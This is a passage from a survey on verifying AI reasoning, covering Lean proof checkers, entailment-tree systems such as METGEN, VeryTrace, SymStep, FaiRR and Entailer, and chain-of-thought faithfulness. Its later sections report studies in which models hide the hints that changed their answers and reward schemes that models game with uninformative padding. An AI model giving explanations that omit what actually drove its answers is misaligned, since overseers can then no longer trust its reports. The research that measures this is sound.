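The main protection has been to run several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a further safeguard, a checker called con-leche that has been proved never to accept a proof of a false statement. Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof. Its guarantee is relative to set theory, so it depends on the consistency of the mathematics used to verify the checker. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked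 to.

A result can also be proved in Lean without the kernel checking all of the proof. A command called native_decide accepts the output of a compiled program, so a proof that uses it also depends on the compiler. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) presents one proof that uses native_decide and a second that relies on the kernel alone. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, doesn't accept proofs that use native_decide.

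### The statement still has to be right

The kernel doesn't check whether a theorem matches what its author meant. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) warns that a formally valid proof may verify a different statement from the intended one. The definitions also have to be correct. If a library defined multiplication incorrectly, a theorem about multiplication could have a valid proof and still be false of ordinary multiplication.

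This is the translation gap again, but it covers much less text. When a solver checks an English explanation, every step needs a faithful translation. In a Lean proof, the intermediate steps don't have to match any English sentences, so people only have to review the final statement and the definitions it uses. For the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematicians Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

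In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. Buzzard, quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. The kernel's approval applies to that corollary, so a reader who wants to rely on the full result has to check the rest another way.

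## How much reasoning a small set of operations can cover

A checker is only useful if someone can write the reasoning in a form it accepts. The opening argument for operations holds only if the available ones can express the reasoning people want done. Bostrom and colleagues expected their approach to generalise only to problems that break down into those operations, so it matters how many problems do.

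A system can fail to prove something that follows from its premises because it lacks a rule that the proof needs. It can also fail because its rules, though sufficient, are so basic that the proof takes hundreds of steps, or because it runs out of time before finding a short proof. Adding a new operation would fix only the first of these problems.

### Few rules and long proofs

The number of rules says little about what a system can prove. Modus ponens is the only rule needed for propositional logic, the logic of "if", "not", "and" and "or", as long as a proof can also use any line that fits one of three patterns of logical truth. One pattern deals with "not", and the other two are:

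- **K:** A → (B → A)
- **S:** (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

The drawback is length. Even "if P then P" takes five lines:

1. P → ((P → P) → P) (K)
2. (P → ((P → P) → P)) → ((P → (P → P)) → (P → P)) (S)
3. (P → (P → P)) → (P → P) (modus ponens, from 1 and 2)
4. P → (P → P) (K)
5. P → P (modus ponens, from 3 and 4)

A system that allows temporary assumptions does this almost at once, by assuming P and observing that P follows.

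Arithmetic takes many more steps. The usual axioms reduce multiplication to repeated addition and addition to counting, so a proof that 17 × 23 = 391 takes more than 400 steps. If a trained model had an independent 1 percent chance of error at each step, only about 2 in 100 attempts would be free of errors. So in practice, a system needs steps of roughly the size that people use.

### The steps people write in EntailmentBank

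Dalvi and colleagues sorted 100 steps from EntailmentBank's trees into six types. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists each type's share of the steps and classifies each type as deductive or inductive. An inductive step here has a conclusion that goes beyond what its premises guarantee.

| Type of step | Share | Shortened example | Class |
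|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 42% | Reflective objects reflect light, and a mirror is a reflective object, so a mirror reflects light | Deductive |
| Inference from a rule | 33% | Species with similar characteristics may share an ancestor, and rhinoceroses and horses have similar characteristics, so they may share an ancestor | Deductive |
| Further specification or conjunction | 15% | Animals need warmth as winter comes, and thick fur keeps them warm, so thick fur can keep them warm as winter comes | Inductive |
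| Inferring a class from properties | 4% | Compounds consist of chemically combined elements, and so does sodium chloride, so it is a compound | Inductive |
| Property inheritance | 4% | An animal's shell is usually hard, and hard things can protect, so the shell is usually hard for protection | Inductive |
| Sequential inference | 3% | Translation follows transcription, transcription goes from DNA to RNA, and translation goes from RNA to proteins, so information flows from DNA to RNA to proteins | Deductive |

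Hong and colleagues chose METGEN's three types to match the first three rows and say these cover over 90 percent of steps. Their shares in the table add up to exactly 90 percent. With a sample of 100, the true figure could be from about 83 to 94 percent.

Three operations can cover so much because the premises contain most of the subject matter. The rule about species and ancestors comes from biology, and the operation only applies it. The list of operations can therefore stay short, but the collection of facts has to include every such rule that a question needs. In the hardest test on EntailmentBank, systems had to retrieve 25 facts from the whole collection. Hong and colleagues found that the retrieved facts lacked at least one that the tree needed in 68 percent of cases. METGEN's trees fully matched the annotators' in only 8.6 percent of cases.

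A step can also be invalid even if its type is covered. METGEN's formula for conjunction is valid, but Lee and colleagues class the corresponding EntailmentBank type as inductive. In the example about fur, conjunction would only join the two premises with "and", but the actual conclusion also assumes that fur still works in winter, which is true but isn't stated. Under Lee and colleagues' classification, 23 percent of EntailmentBank's steps belong to types that don't guarantee the conclusion.

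ParaPattern's substitution model drew valid conclusions for 85 percent of the substitution steps in a 100-step sample from EntailmentBank, but for only 57 percent of all the steps. A model trained on EntailmentBank itself reached 69 percent. Substitutions made up 41 of the steps, so they account for about 35 of the substitution model's 57 valid conclusions. The other 22 or so came from the remaining 59 steps. In one of these, the premises were that gaps appear in the fossil record if changes in rock destroy fossils, and that fossils are destroyed when sedimentary rock becomes metamorphic. The model correctly concluded that this change leaves gaps in the record.

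Bostrom and colleagues suspect that the model learned from the paraphrased training data to substitute other kinds of phrases as well as nouns. Applying its rule loosely lets the model cover more reasoning, but it also produced the inference about New York's location, which follows an unsound pattern.

METGEN is also limited to operations that combine exactly two statements. In 26 percent of the test trees, at least one step has three or more premises, so METGEN could not match those trees exactly. Splitting such a step makes little logical difference. For example, a step from A, B and C to D can become one step that joins A and B into a single statement and another that combines this statement with C to reach D. But the extra step adds another chance of error. If each step has an 82 percent chance of being valid, as SCSearch's did, and errors are independent, two steps are both valid only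 67 percent of the time.

Exact matching also understates how many trees are good. Dalvi and colleagues rated 50 of EntailmentWriter's trees by hand and accepted 58 percent, while automatic matching accepted about 36 percent. The most common reason for the difference was that a tree grouped the right facts in another valid way. Human raters accepted 53 out of 100 METGEN trees built from relevant facts only, while 36 matched exactly.

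First-order logic has a complete set of proof rules, but that alone doesn't help much with these steps. Lee and colleagues translated each sentence in EntailmentBank's steps into a formula separately, then ran a theorem prover on the results. With GPT-4o as the translator, the prover confirmed 2.9 percent of the steps. A small model trained for the task reached 7.4 percent, or 32.8 percent when the prover could use any of 16 translations of each sentence. Part of the problem is that a translator may write "ash" in one formula and "ashCloud" in another, and no rule of logic connects the two.

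The training rewarded translations that made proofs succeed, which risked teaching the translator to write formulas stronger than the original sentences. When the prover could choose among 16 translations, training raised the share of confirmed steps by at least 5.6 percentage points for every type, including the inductive ones. A sound prover can't derive a conclusion that goes beyond its premises, so either some of the inductive steps were actually deductive, or the translator had learned to write such formulas.

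### Proofs that the search does not find

SCSearch gives clear evidence that a search can miss proofs that exist. Its simplest version tries pairs of statements in the order they arise. It reached 33.5 percent of the true goals when it had only relevant premises, but 5.3 percent when irrelevant premises were added to bring the total to 25. Extra premises can't invalidate a proof, so the drop is due to the search. The program uses up its 20 attempts on pairs of premises without ever building on a conclusion.

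With the same irrelevant premises, a heuristic trained to take the goal into account raised the figure to 47.4 percent, and a better step model raised it to 52.9 percent. The system may have reached some of the remaining goals without recording them as reached, because its test for reaching a goal misses about a third of real entailments.

Bostrom and colleagues compared this with a model that writes whole trees, which scored 100 percent, but the two figures measure different things. The whole-tree model first writes T or F to indicate whether the goal follows, and writes a tree only after T. Its score is the share of true goals for which it wrote T, so a program that always wrote T would also score 100 percent. No test checks whether the tree supports the answer.

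The whole-tree model was the better choice for someone who only wanted to know whether a goal followed. In a random pair of one true and one false goal, it gave the true goal the higher score about 95 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for SCSearch.

A fairer measure of proving would be the share of true goals that get a fully valid tree. Bostrom and colleagues' estimates of how many trees are error-free imply a share of about 31 percent for SCSearch (0.529 × 0.58) and about 35 percent for the whole-tree model. These rough figures suggest that SCSearch did not prove more goals, although the proofs it gave were more reliable.

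### VeryTrace and the catch-all deduction

Another way to cover more reasoning is to add an operation that accepts anything. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, do this in a system that checks a model's solution and sends it back for repair:

1. A language model solves the problem in numbered steps.
2. Another model reads only the problem and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. It can't drop a constraint to excuse a faulty solution, because it hasn't seen the solution.
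3. A further model translates the solution into a structured record, in which each step lists the facts and earlier steps it uses.
4. A program and a language model check the record.
5. If a check fails, the first model gets a report of the error and tries again, for up to five rounds.

Steps that compute something contain an assignment, such as x = 2 * 15. The program runs it and compares the result with the value in the solution. One line of code replaces hundreds of steps from the axioms of arithmetic, so the steps don't have to be tiny. The program also checks that no step depends on a later one and tests constraints such as "the robot is not at [2, 3]" after every step.

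Each deductive step must be labelled with one of four schemas: modus ponens; conjunction (from A and B, infer "A and B"); transitivity (from x = y and y = z, infer x = z); or direct deduction, which requires only that the conclusion follow from the premises.

VeryTrace can cover every inference because a model can label any of them as direct deduction. But direct deduction has no pattern that a program could check. The instructions to the translator use it even for simple inferences, such as concluding that a robot facing east faces north after turning left. Zhong and colleagues don't report how many deductions use this fallback.

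Naming a stricter schema doesn't make the check exact either, because the record contains the premises and conclusion as English sentences and a language model judges whether the step is correct. The solution can also introduce its own assumptions, because the translator is instructed to add them to the list. A language model checks these assumptions only for consistency with the problem, so false ones can pass, as in LogicTrack.

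The main results for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, which also did the translating and judging, were:

| | AIME 2025 | Robot planning | Kinship stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without checking | 83.33% | 60.33% | 36.00% |
| Correct with Chain-of-Verification | 86.67% | 70.00% | 70.33% |
| Correct with VeryTrace | 90.00% | 89.33% | 70.00% |
| Computation checks done by running code | 80.7% | 62–71% | 2.8% |

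Chain-of-Verification is a simpler method in which the model writes questions to check its own answer and then revises it. VeryTrace's gain on AIME is two of the 30 problems, which could easily be chance. The planning result is much stronger, with VeryTrace solving 268 of 300 tasks, 58 more than Chain-of-Verification.

On the kinship stories, where a model must work out how two people are related, VeryTrace only roughly matched the simpler method. The paper lists 1,048 questions for this test, but the percentages it reports correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 300, which would mean the two methods differed by one question.

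"A mother's brother is an uncle" is a strict rule, and a program with a table of such kinship rules could apply them exactly. VeryTrace has no such table, though someone could add one. Its transitivity schema covers only equality, so nearly everything goes to the language model.

Running code may also matter less than the table suggests. Zhong and colleagues tested a version in which a language model did all the constraint and computation checks. That version solved 25 AIME problems instead of 27, and 260 planning tasks instead of 271. Both differences could be due to chance. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the structured record and the repeated attempts.

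In a separate test on grade-school maths, VeryTrace's checker accepted 9.7 percent of flawed solutions and rejected 11.4 percent of correct ones. Passing the check makes a solution more trustworthy but doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their short list forces some reasoning into coarse steps, and they hope to add case analysis and induction. For example, one can show that n² + n is always even by considering even and odd n separately. Without a schema for cases, the whole argument may have to go into the record as one direct deduction, which is hard to check and explains little.

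### SymStep checks consistency, not entailment

A program can do more of the checking when a problem has a fixed set of possible answers. *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses logic grid puzzles, in which clues determine, for example, who owns which pet. The model makes one claim at a time, such as "Alice, pet, Cat", and a program keeps a table of the values still possible for each person.

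Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol own a cat, a dog and a fish, one each. If the model outputs the claim that Alice has the cat, the program removes "cat" from Bob's and Carol's lists. If the next claim is that Bob has the dog, only the fish is left for Carol, and the program fills that in. The program would now reject a claim that Carol has the cat and return a message explaining the contradiction.

These checks are exact, but they test consistency and not entailment. Let D be the claims accepted so far, R the rule that everyone has a different pet, C the clues and c the new claim. The two tests are:

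- **Consistency:** D ∪ R ∪ {c} is satisfiable.
- **Entailment:** C ∪ D ∪ R ∪ {¬c} is unsatisfiable.

SymStep's table starts with every value marked as possible for every person, and the program never enters the clues into it. If a clue rules out a dog for Alice but the model's first claim is that she has one, the program accepts the claim. Usmanova and colleagues state this limit clearly and leave it to the model to follow the clues.

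As described, the program can also miss a contradiction for a while. If the model claims in turn that Alice, Bob and Carol don't have the cat, each person still has two pets on their list. The program accepts all three claims even though one of them must have the cat. It finds the contradiction only when the model next assigns a pet.

SymStep still helped Claude Haiku a great deal. On 35 small puzzles from a public benchmark, the model solved none with chain-of-thought prompting, 28 with SymStep, and 34 with a version that also gives hints about which undecided entry has the fewest values left. The score of zero is surprisingly low, since some of the puzzles have only two houses, and the way the program read answers may partly explain it. Usmanova and colleagues report that the program misread the longer answers of another model, Claude Sonnet.

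A further experiment tested the hints and the error messages separately, using six puzzles and three runs. The model solved every puzzle with hints alone and 72 percent with error messages alone. The failures with error messages came from repeating steps without making progress, not from contradictions. As with SCSearch, the main obstacle was deciding what to try next.

The format can reduce accuracy outside such puzzles. On 35 algebra questions, SymStep got 23 right without hints, compared with 31 for chain-of-thought prompting. With hints, SymStep also got 31.

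### Induction, abduction and estimation

Some reasoning can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so no set of sound operations, however large, can cover it.

One example is induction, meaning generalising from cases. Every copper sample tested so far conducts electricity, so we conclude that all copper does. This is good reasoning, but the premise doesn't rule out an exception among the untested samples. Mathematical induction, which was used to prove that sound rules preserve truth, is deductive despite its name.

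Abduction is inference to the best explanation of an observation. For example, the street is wet, and rain makes streets wet, so it probably rained. Without "probably", the argument has the form "Q; if P then Q; so P", which is invalid because a street-cleaning lorry could also have wet the street. Doctors and mechanics routinely use abduction, and they choose between explanations by judging how likely each one is.

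Hong and colleagues call METGEN's backward modules abductive because they guess a premise that would account for a conclusion. METGEN then tries to prove the guess from the remaining facts, which may take several steps. The finished tree runs from premises to conclusion, so the unsound guessing step isn't part of the proof. It can still help to find one, since removing these modules lowered exact matches from 28.0 to 27.0 percent when the premises included irrelevant facts.

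Estimation mixes deduction with judgement. Suppose a city has between 0.9 and 1.1 million people, who each eat between 0.2 and 0.5 loaves of bread a day. It follows that together they eat between 180,000 and 550,000 loaves a day. "About 300,000" is a more useful answer, but these premises don't entail it.

Advice has a similar gap. Dalvi and colleagues gave a version of EntailmentWriter the question of what someone with an injured ankle should do, along with the answer "ice it". The model wrote that icing an injured body part can reduce pain and that an ankle is a body part, so icing an injured ankle can reduce pain. The substitution is correct, but it doesn't show that the person *should* ice the ankle, which also depends on what they want and whether something else would work better.

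One way to bring such reasoning into a valid chain is to state the uncertainty as a probability. Suppose the chance of rain last night was 0.3, the street is wet after 90 percent of rainy nights, and it is wet after 20 percent of dry ones. Bayes' theorem then gives:

P(rain | wet) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

A program can check this calculation exactly, and it can also check the exceptions that are assumed not to apply in a chain. But someone still has to supply the three starting numbers, and the result is only a 0.66 probability that it rained. If those numbers are right, an operation that turned this result into "it rained" would be wrong about one time in three.

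## What a checked chain reveals about the model that produced it

A program can check that every step in a chain is valid without using any information about the model that wrote it. The check helps people judge the answer, but many also read a chain to learn why the model gave that answer. For that, the chain must be faithful, meaning that it describes how the model actually reached its answer.

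### Four combinations of validity and faithfulness

Suppose someone asks a model whether 91 is a prime number. One chain is that 91 = 7 × 13, so 91 has a factor other than 1 and itself and is not prime. This is valid. Another chain is that all primes above 2 are odd and 91 is odd, so 91 is prime. This is invalid because it reverses an implication. Either chain can be faithful or unfaithful:

| | The model used the chain to reach its answer | The model settled on its answer before writing the chain |
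|---|---|---|
| **Every step is valid** | The model tries small factors, finds that 7 × 13 = 91, and answers "no" for that reason | A note in the prompt gives the answer "no". The model adopts it, then offers 7 × 13 = 91 as its reason |
| **A step is invalid** | The model reasons that primes above 2 are odd and 91 is odd, and answers "yes" for that reason | A note in the prompt gives the answer "yes". The model adopts it, then offers the argument about odd numbers |

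The two chains in each row can match word for word, so a reader can't tell which column a chain belongs in by checking its steps. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes this point about chains in general and uses a stronger test, which is to change a step and see what the model writes next. The answer should follow from the altered step if the model is reasoning step by step, but stays the same if the model is skipping that step.

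*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful from unfaithful reasoning by the paths from prompt to answer. In faithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer through the chain (P → C → A), whereas in unfaithful reasoning it also influences the answer directly (P → A).

A chain is faithful only if the model's answer depends on it, but that dependence is not enough. A note in the prompt might lead a model to choose one argument over another, and the answer could then depend on that argument even though the chain never mentions the note. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, therefore claim only to measure whether the chain affects the answer, not whether it describes the model's internal computation.

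### Faithful by construction

One way to make an answer depend on its chain is to build a system that has no other route to the answer. Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022), in *FaiRR*, did this for puzzles like the one about Charlie, using three separately trained models:

1. The rule selector receives the statement in question, the facts and the rules. It picks one rule, such as "anyone blue is kind", or decides to stop.
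2. The fact selector receives the statement, the chosen rule and the facts, and picks the facts that the rule needs, such as "Charlie is blue".
3. The composer receives only the chosen rule and facts, and writes a conclusion, "Charlie is kind".

The conclusion becomes another fact, and the process repeats until the rule selector stops. A simple program then searches the facts for the statement or its negation. It answers "true" if it finds the statement, "false" if it finds the negation, and "unknown" if it finds neither. The proof is a record of what the selectors picked, so no model has to write it separately.

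The argument for faithfulness is that the program can't answer "true" unless the statement is there, and the composer can write a conclusion only from the premises shown. By contrast, the whole-tree model that Bostrom and colleagues compared with SCSearch writes its verdict, T or F, before the tree. A language model writes from left to right, so a tree that comes after the verdict can't have influenced it. The model may have worked out something like the tree internally, but nothing in its design ensures this.

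Even when a model writes one step at a time, the premises it cites may not explain its conclusion. ProofWriter's iterative version has all the facts and rules in its input, and writes each conclusion before it cites the premises. Sanyal and colleagues took some puzzles it had got wrong, deleted the irrelevant sentences and put them back one by one. Given "If someone is blue then they are quiet" and "Chris is blue", ProofWriter correctly concluded that Chris is quiet. When they added "Steve is blue", it concluded that Dave is quiet, although no Dave appeared in the input, and still cited the sentence about Chris. The cited sentences hadn't changed, so they can't explain the new conclusion. Because the test used only puzzles ProofWriter had got wrong, it doesn't show how often this happens.

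FaiRR also handled unfamiliar names better than ProofWriter. When Sanyal and colleagues replaced the names in the puzzles with ones absent from the training data, FaiRR answered 96.8 percent correctly and ProofWriter 89.6 percent. With the original names, ProofWriter was slightly ahead, at 99.8 percent to 99.2 percent. This fits the idea that a model with less in its input has fewer accidental patterns to exploit. However, FaiRR's advantage did not extend to unfamiliar adjectives.

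A chain can be faithful in this sense and still contain invalid steps. In a sample of 50 of FaiRR's errors, a fifth occurred because the composer generated a wrong conclusion from the selected premises, and the rest because the rule selector stopped too early. When the selector stops too early, the program may answer "unknown" with no proof to explain it.

### What the construction leaves hidden

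The design determines which sentences the composer receives, but not how it uses them. As in the earlier example about copper and circuits, a step model can fill a gap with knowledge from its original training, even when the goal is hidden. The proof then correctly lists the model's inputs but omits a premise the model used. FaiRR is less exposed to this problem because its puzzles are about invented people, so the model has no facts about them from training. For real subjects, one could test for the problem by replacing "copper" with a made-up word and checking whether the model still draws the conclusion.

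The proof also doesn't explain the selectors' choices. Both of FaiRR's selectors receive the statement in question, so the goal influences what the composer has to work with. The proof records which rule the selector picked, but not why or what it passed over.

This is harmless if all the available facts are true and every step is valid, because the conclusion will then be true whichever facts are selected. But real collections can contain false statements. If one contains "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins don't fly", a controller trying to show that penguins fly can pick the first two sentences and leave out the third. Someone who reads only the finished proof won't know that the third was available. The proof accurately shows how the system derived its conclusion, but not that the system selected its starting facts to suit that conclusion.

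### Entailer, a system that supplies its own premises

The problem is harder when the model also writes the starting facts. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, built a system that works backwards from each possible answer to a question. A single model has three jobs: to write premises that would support a hypothesis, to score how likely a statement is to be true, and to score whether a step is valid. All scores are between 0 and 1. The score for a one-step proof is

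proof score = (product of the premises' scores) × (score for the step).

One of the paper's hypotheses is that a suit of armour conducts electricity. The model gave this an uncertain score, but gave high scores to the premises that a suit of armour is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. Suppose the hypothesis has a direct score of 0.6, the premises 0.95 and 0.98, and the step 0.97. The proof score is then about 0.90. This is higher than 0.6, so the program keeps the proof and tries to support each premise in the same way. It then chooses the answer with the highest-scoring proof.

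Tafjord and colleagues call these proofs faithful and truthful, but they define "faithful" to mean that the answer follows from the reasoning, and "truthful" to mean that the proof reflects the model's own beliefs. They count a statement as a belief if the model answers "yes" when asked whether it is true.

Entailer's proofs are partly faithful in the sense used here, because their scores decide the answer. But the model writes the premises with the hypothesis in its input, and it will write some for any hypothesis. For the false claim that a rabbit has six legs, it can produce the premises that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs. Whether it accepts a hypothesis therefore depends on the scores, which the proof doesn't explain. The scorer also receives the hypothesis when it judges a step, so it could rate an invalid step highly because the hypothesis sounds true.

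Sometimes the proof adds almost nothing to a direct guess. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that Entailer got wrong although the model's direct answer was right. In about 20 percent, one premise nearly repeated the hypothesis, so scoring the premise was much the same as scoring the hypothesis. Another 27 percent had other reasoning faults. In one of these, an invalid chain determined the answer by concluding that cooking food requires building a fire, from the premises that cooking requires heating the food and that fire can heat things.

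Proofs had little effect on accuracy. On one set of science questions, Entailer and the direct method both scored 75.2 percent. Tafjord and colleagues also tried choosing whichever answer had the highest score from either method. For 16.8 percent of the questions, that answer was not the one with the best proof, so the displayed proof could not explain the choice.

### Whether reasoning models report what influenced them

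Most current reasoning models have no such structure, so they can always reach an answer from the prompt without relying on the written chain. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested how often models do this without saying so, by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggested answer, and looking at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer chain is not a sign that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

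Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates depend partly on what counts as an acknowledgement, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' working text but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but it may also be missing because final answers are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, someone who reads only the final explanation usually won't learn about the hint.

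*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also produce unfaithful chains on ordinary questions without hints. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. For example, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A. The paper found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

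A model relies more on its chain when the problem is harder. Jia and Mu put an error into one step of a correct chain, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. When they changed a number in a grade-school maths problem, the error led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer only 3.9 percent of the time. On harder arithmetic, the same kind of error led to a wrong answer 64.5 percent of the time. On easy problems, the model can apparently get the answer from the question alone.

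Recovering from a planted error is weak evidence that a chain was unfaithful, because a model might rely on a correct step and still override an incorrect one. It was also hard to tell whether the model had ignored the error or openly corrected it, since the share of recoveries that a language model judged to be silent ranged from 4 to 89 percent depending on its instructions.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoided planting errors. They stopped a model at each step of its chain and had it finish the problem 50 times from there. The importance of step a, after the text s, is

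A(s, a) = P(same final answer | s and a) − P(same final answer | s).

In one geometry problem, two of the model's steps began by raising the possibility of an error. Only one of them, which uncovered a wrong sign in a coordinate, changed the probability of the model reaching its final answer, raising it from about 52 to 94 percent.

For a small Qwen model without extended reasoning, only 1.8 percent of steps clearly changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Other models had trouble identifying these steps from the text, even after training. In chains with wrong answers, 55 to 60 percent of the steps they rated in the top 0.5 percent for importance were in fact important, compared with only 8 to 16 percent in chains with right answers.

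Du and colleagues note that a logically necessary step can still score zero on this measure, because the model would have made an equivalent step anyway. The measure identifies which steps changed what the model was likely to answer, so its results can differ from a proof checker's, which show which steps support the conclusion.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between whether a chain was faithful and whether its answer was correct. Most of the 2026 experiments used small or older open models, so their exact rates may not apply to the best current models.

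### Whether rewarding checked steps makes chains more faithful

PRoSFI's reward for verified steps greatly increased the share of valid chains. Chen and colleagues measured whether the answers were right and the reasoning valid, but not whether the model's answers depended on the steps. A valid proof gets the same reward whether the model used it or wrote it afterwards, so the reward can't separate the two columns of the table above. These results therefore show only that the text improved.

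Rewards for individual steps can also produce padding. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that a model rewarded for sentences that agreed with its source learned to write correct sentences that added no information. The remedy was to penalise repetition.

In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) tried to tie explanations to a checker more directly by training small models so that the checker's verdict could be read from their internal activity as they wrote an explanation. In a test on computer code, the verdict could be read 98.6 percent of the time, yet the explanations described unrelated algorithms. The claims attached to the explanations were correct, so checking those claims would not have exposed the problem.

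More encouraging evidence comes from rewarding dependence itself. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used two measures. For dependence, they cut the chain off after each piece k and compared the probability of the final answer at that point, pₖ, with its probability after the whole chain of T pieces, p_T:

dependence = average over k of D(pₖ, p_T),

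where D is a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities. The score is near zero if the answer was already settled before the chain began. For sufficiency, they removed the answer from the chain and tested whether another model gave the same answer with and without the original question.

Training a small Qwen model on final answers alone lowered dependence on 19 of 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Adding either measure to the reward generally raised both, with about the same accuracy. Training a model to write chains that are more useful to another reader can therefore make it rely on them more. But sufficiency is a looser standard than validity, since a strong model reading the chain can fill in missing steps, so this result doesn't show whether a reward like PRoSFI's would have the same effect.

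Cutting off a chain also removes information, so a model can exploit a reward based on truncation by writing less informative steps. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, shuffled the steps instead and rewarded the model if this made its answer less likely. A small Gemma model trained this way acknowledged 34.0 percent of the hints that changed its answer, compared with 20.2 percent for the best alternative, but still left about two-thirds unmentioned.

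### Chains that people can check but not follow

A faithful, valid chain is still of little use to a reader who can't follow it. Smaller steps are easier to check one at a time, but a chain needs more of them, so the reader may lose track of the overall argument. For example, the five-line proof of "if P then P" is harder to understand than the statement it proves.

Some evidence suggests that people like short proofs. Six annotators from the institute that built Entailer compared 100 of its one-step proofs with explanations from Macaw, an earlier question-answering system, without knowing which was which. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70 percent of Entailer's proofs and 34 percent of Macaw's explanations. They preferred Entailer's in 57 percent of cases and Macaw's in 23 percent. All the explanations were for correct answers, so the study didn't test whether proofs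 help people catch mistakes.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports a controlled study in which people verified reasoning more accurately and quickly with interactive formats, including a graph, than with an ordinary written chain. How well people check a chain can therefore depend on its display as well as its content.

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool for longer chains that checks facts and logic and shows visually where errors may be. The paper also criticises interfaces that summarise or hide the intermediate steps, because readers lose context they need.

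As a compromise, a program can show only the answer of an entailment tree and the few statements directly beneath it, and let the reader open any branch that seems doubtful. If a solver has checked the hidden steps, the reader can concentrate on the starting facts and the main line of argument. This works as long as the visible statements are part of the proof. If a language model writes a separate summary, the solver's checks don't cover it, and the summary may be neither valid nor faithful.
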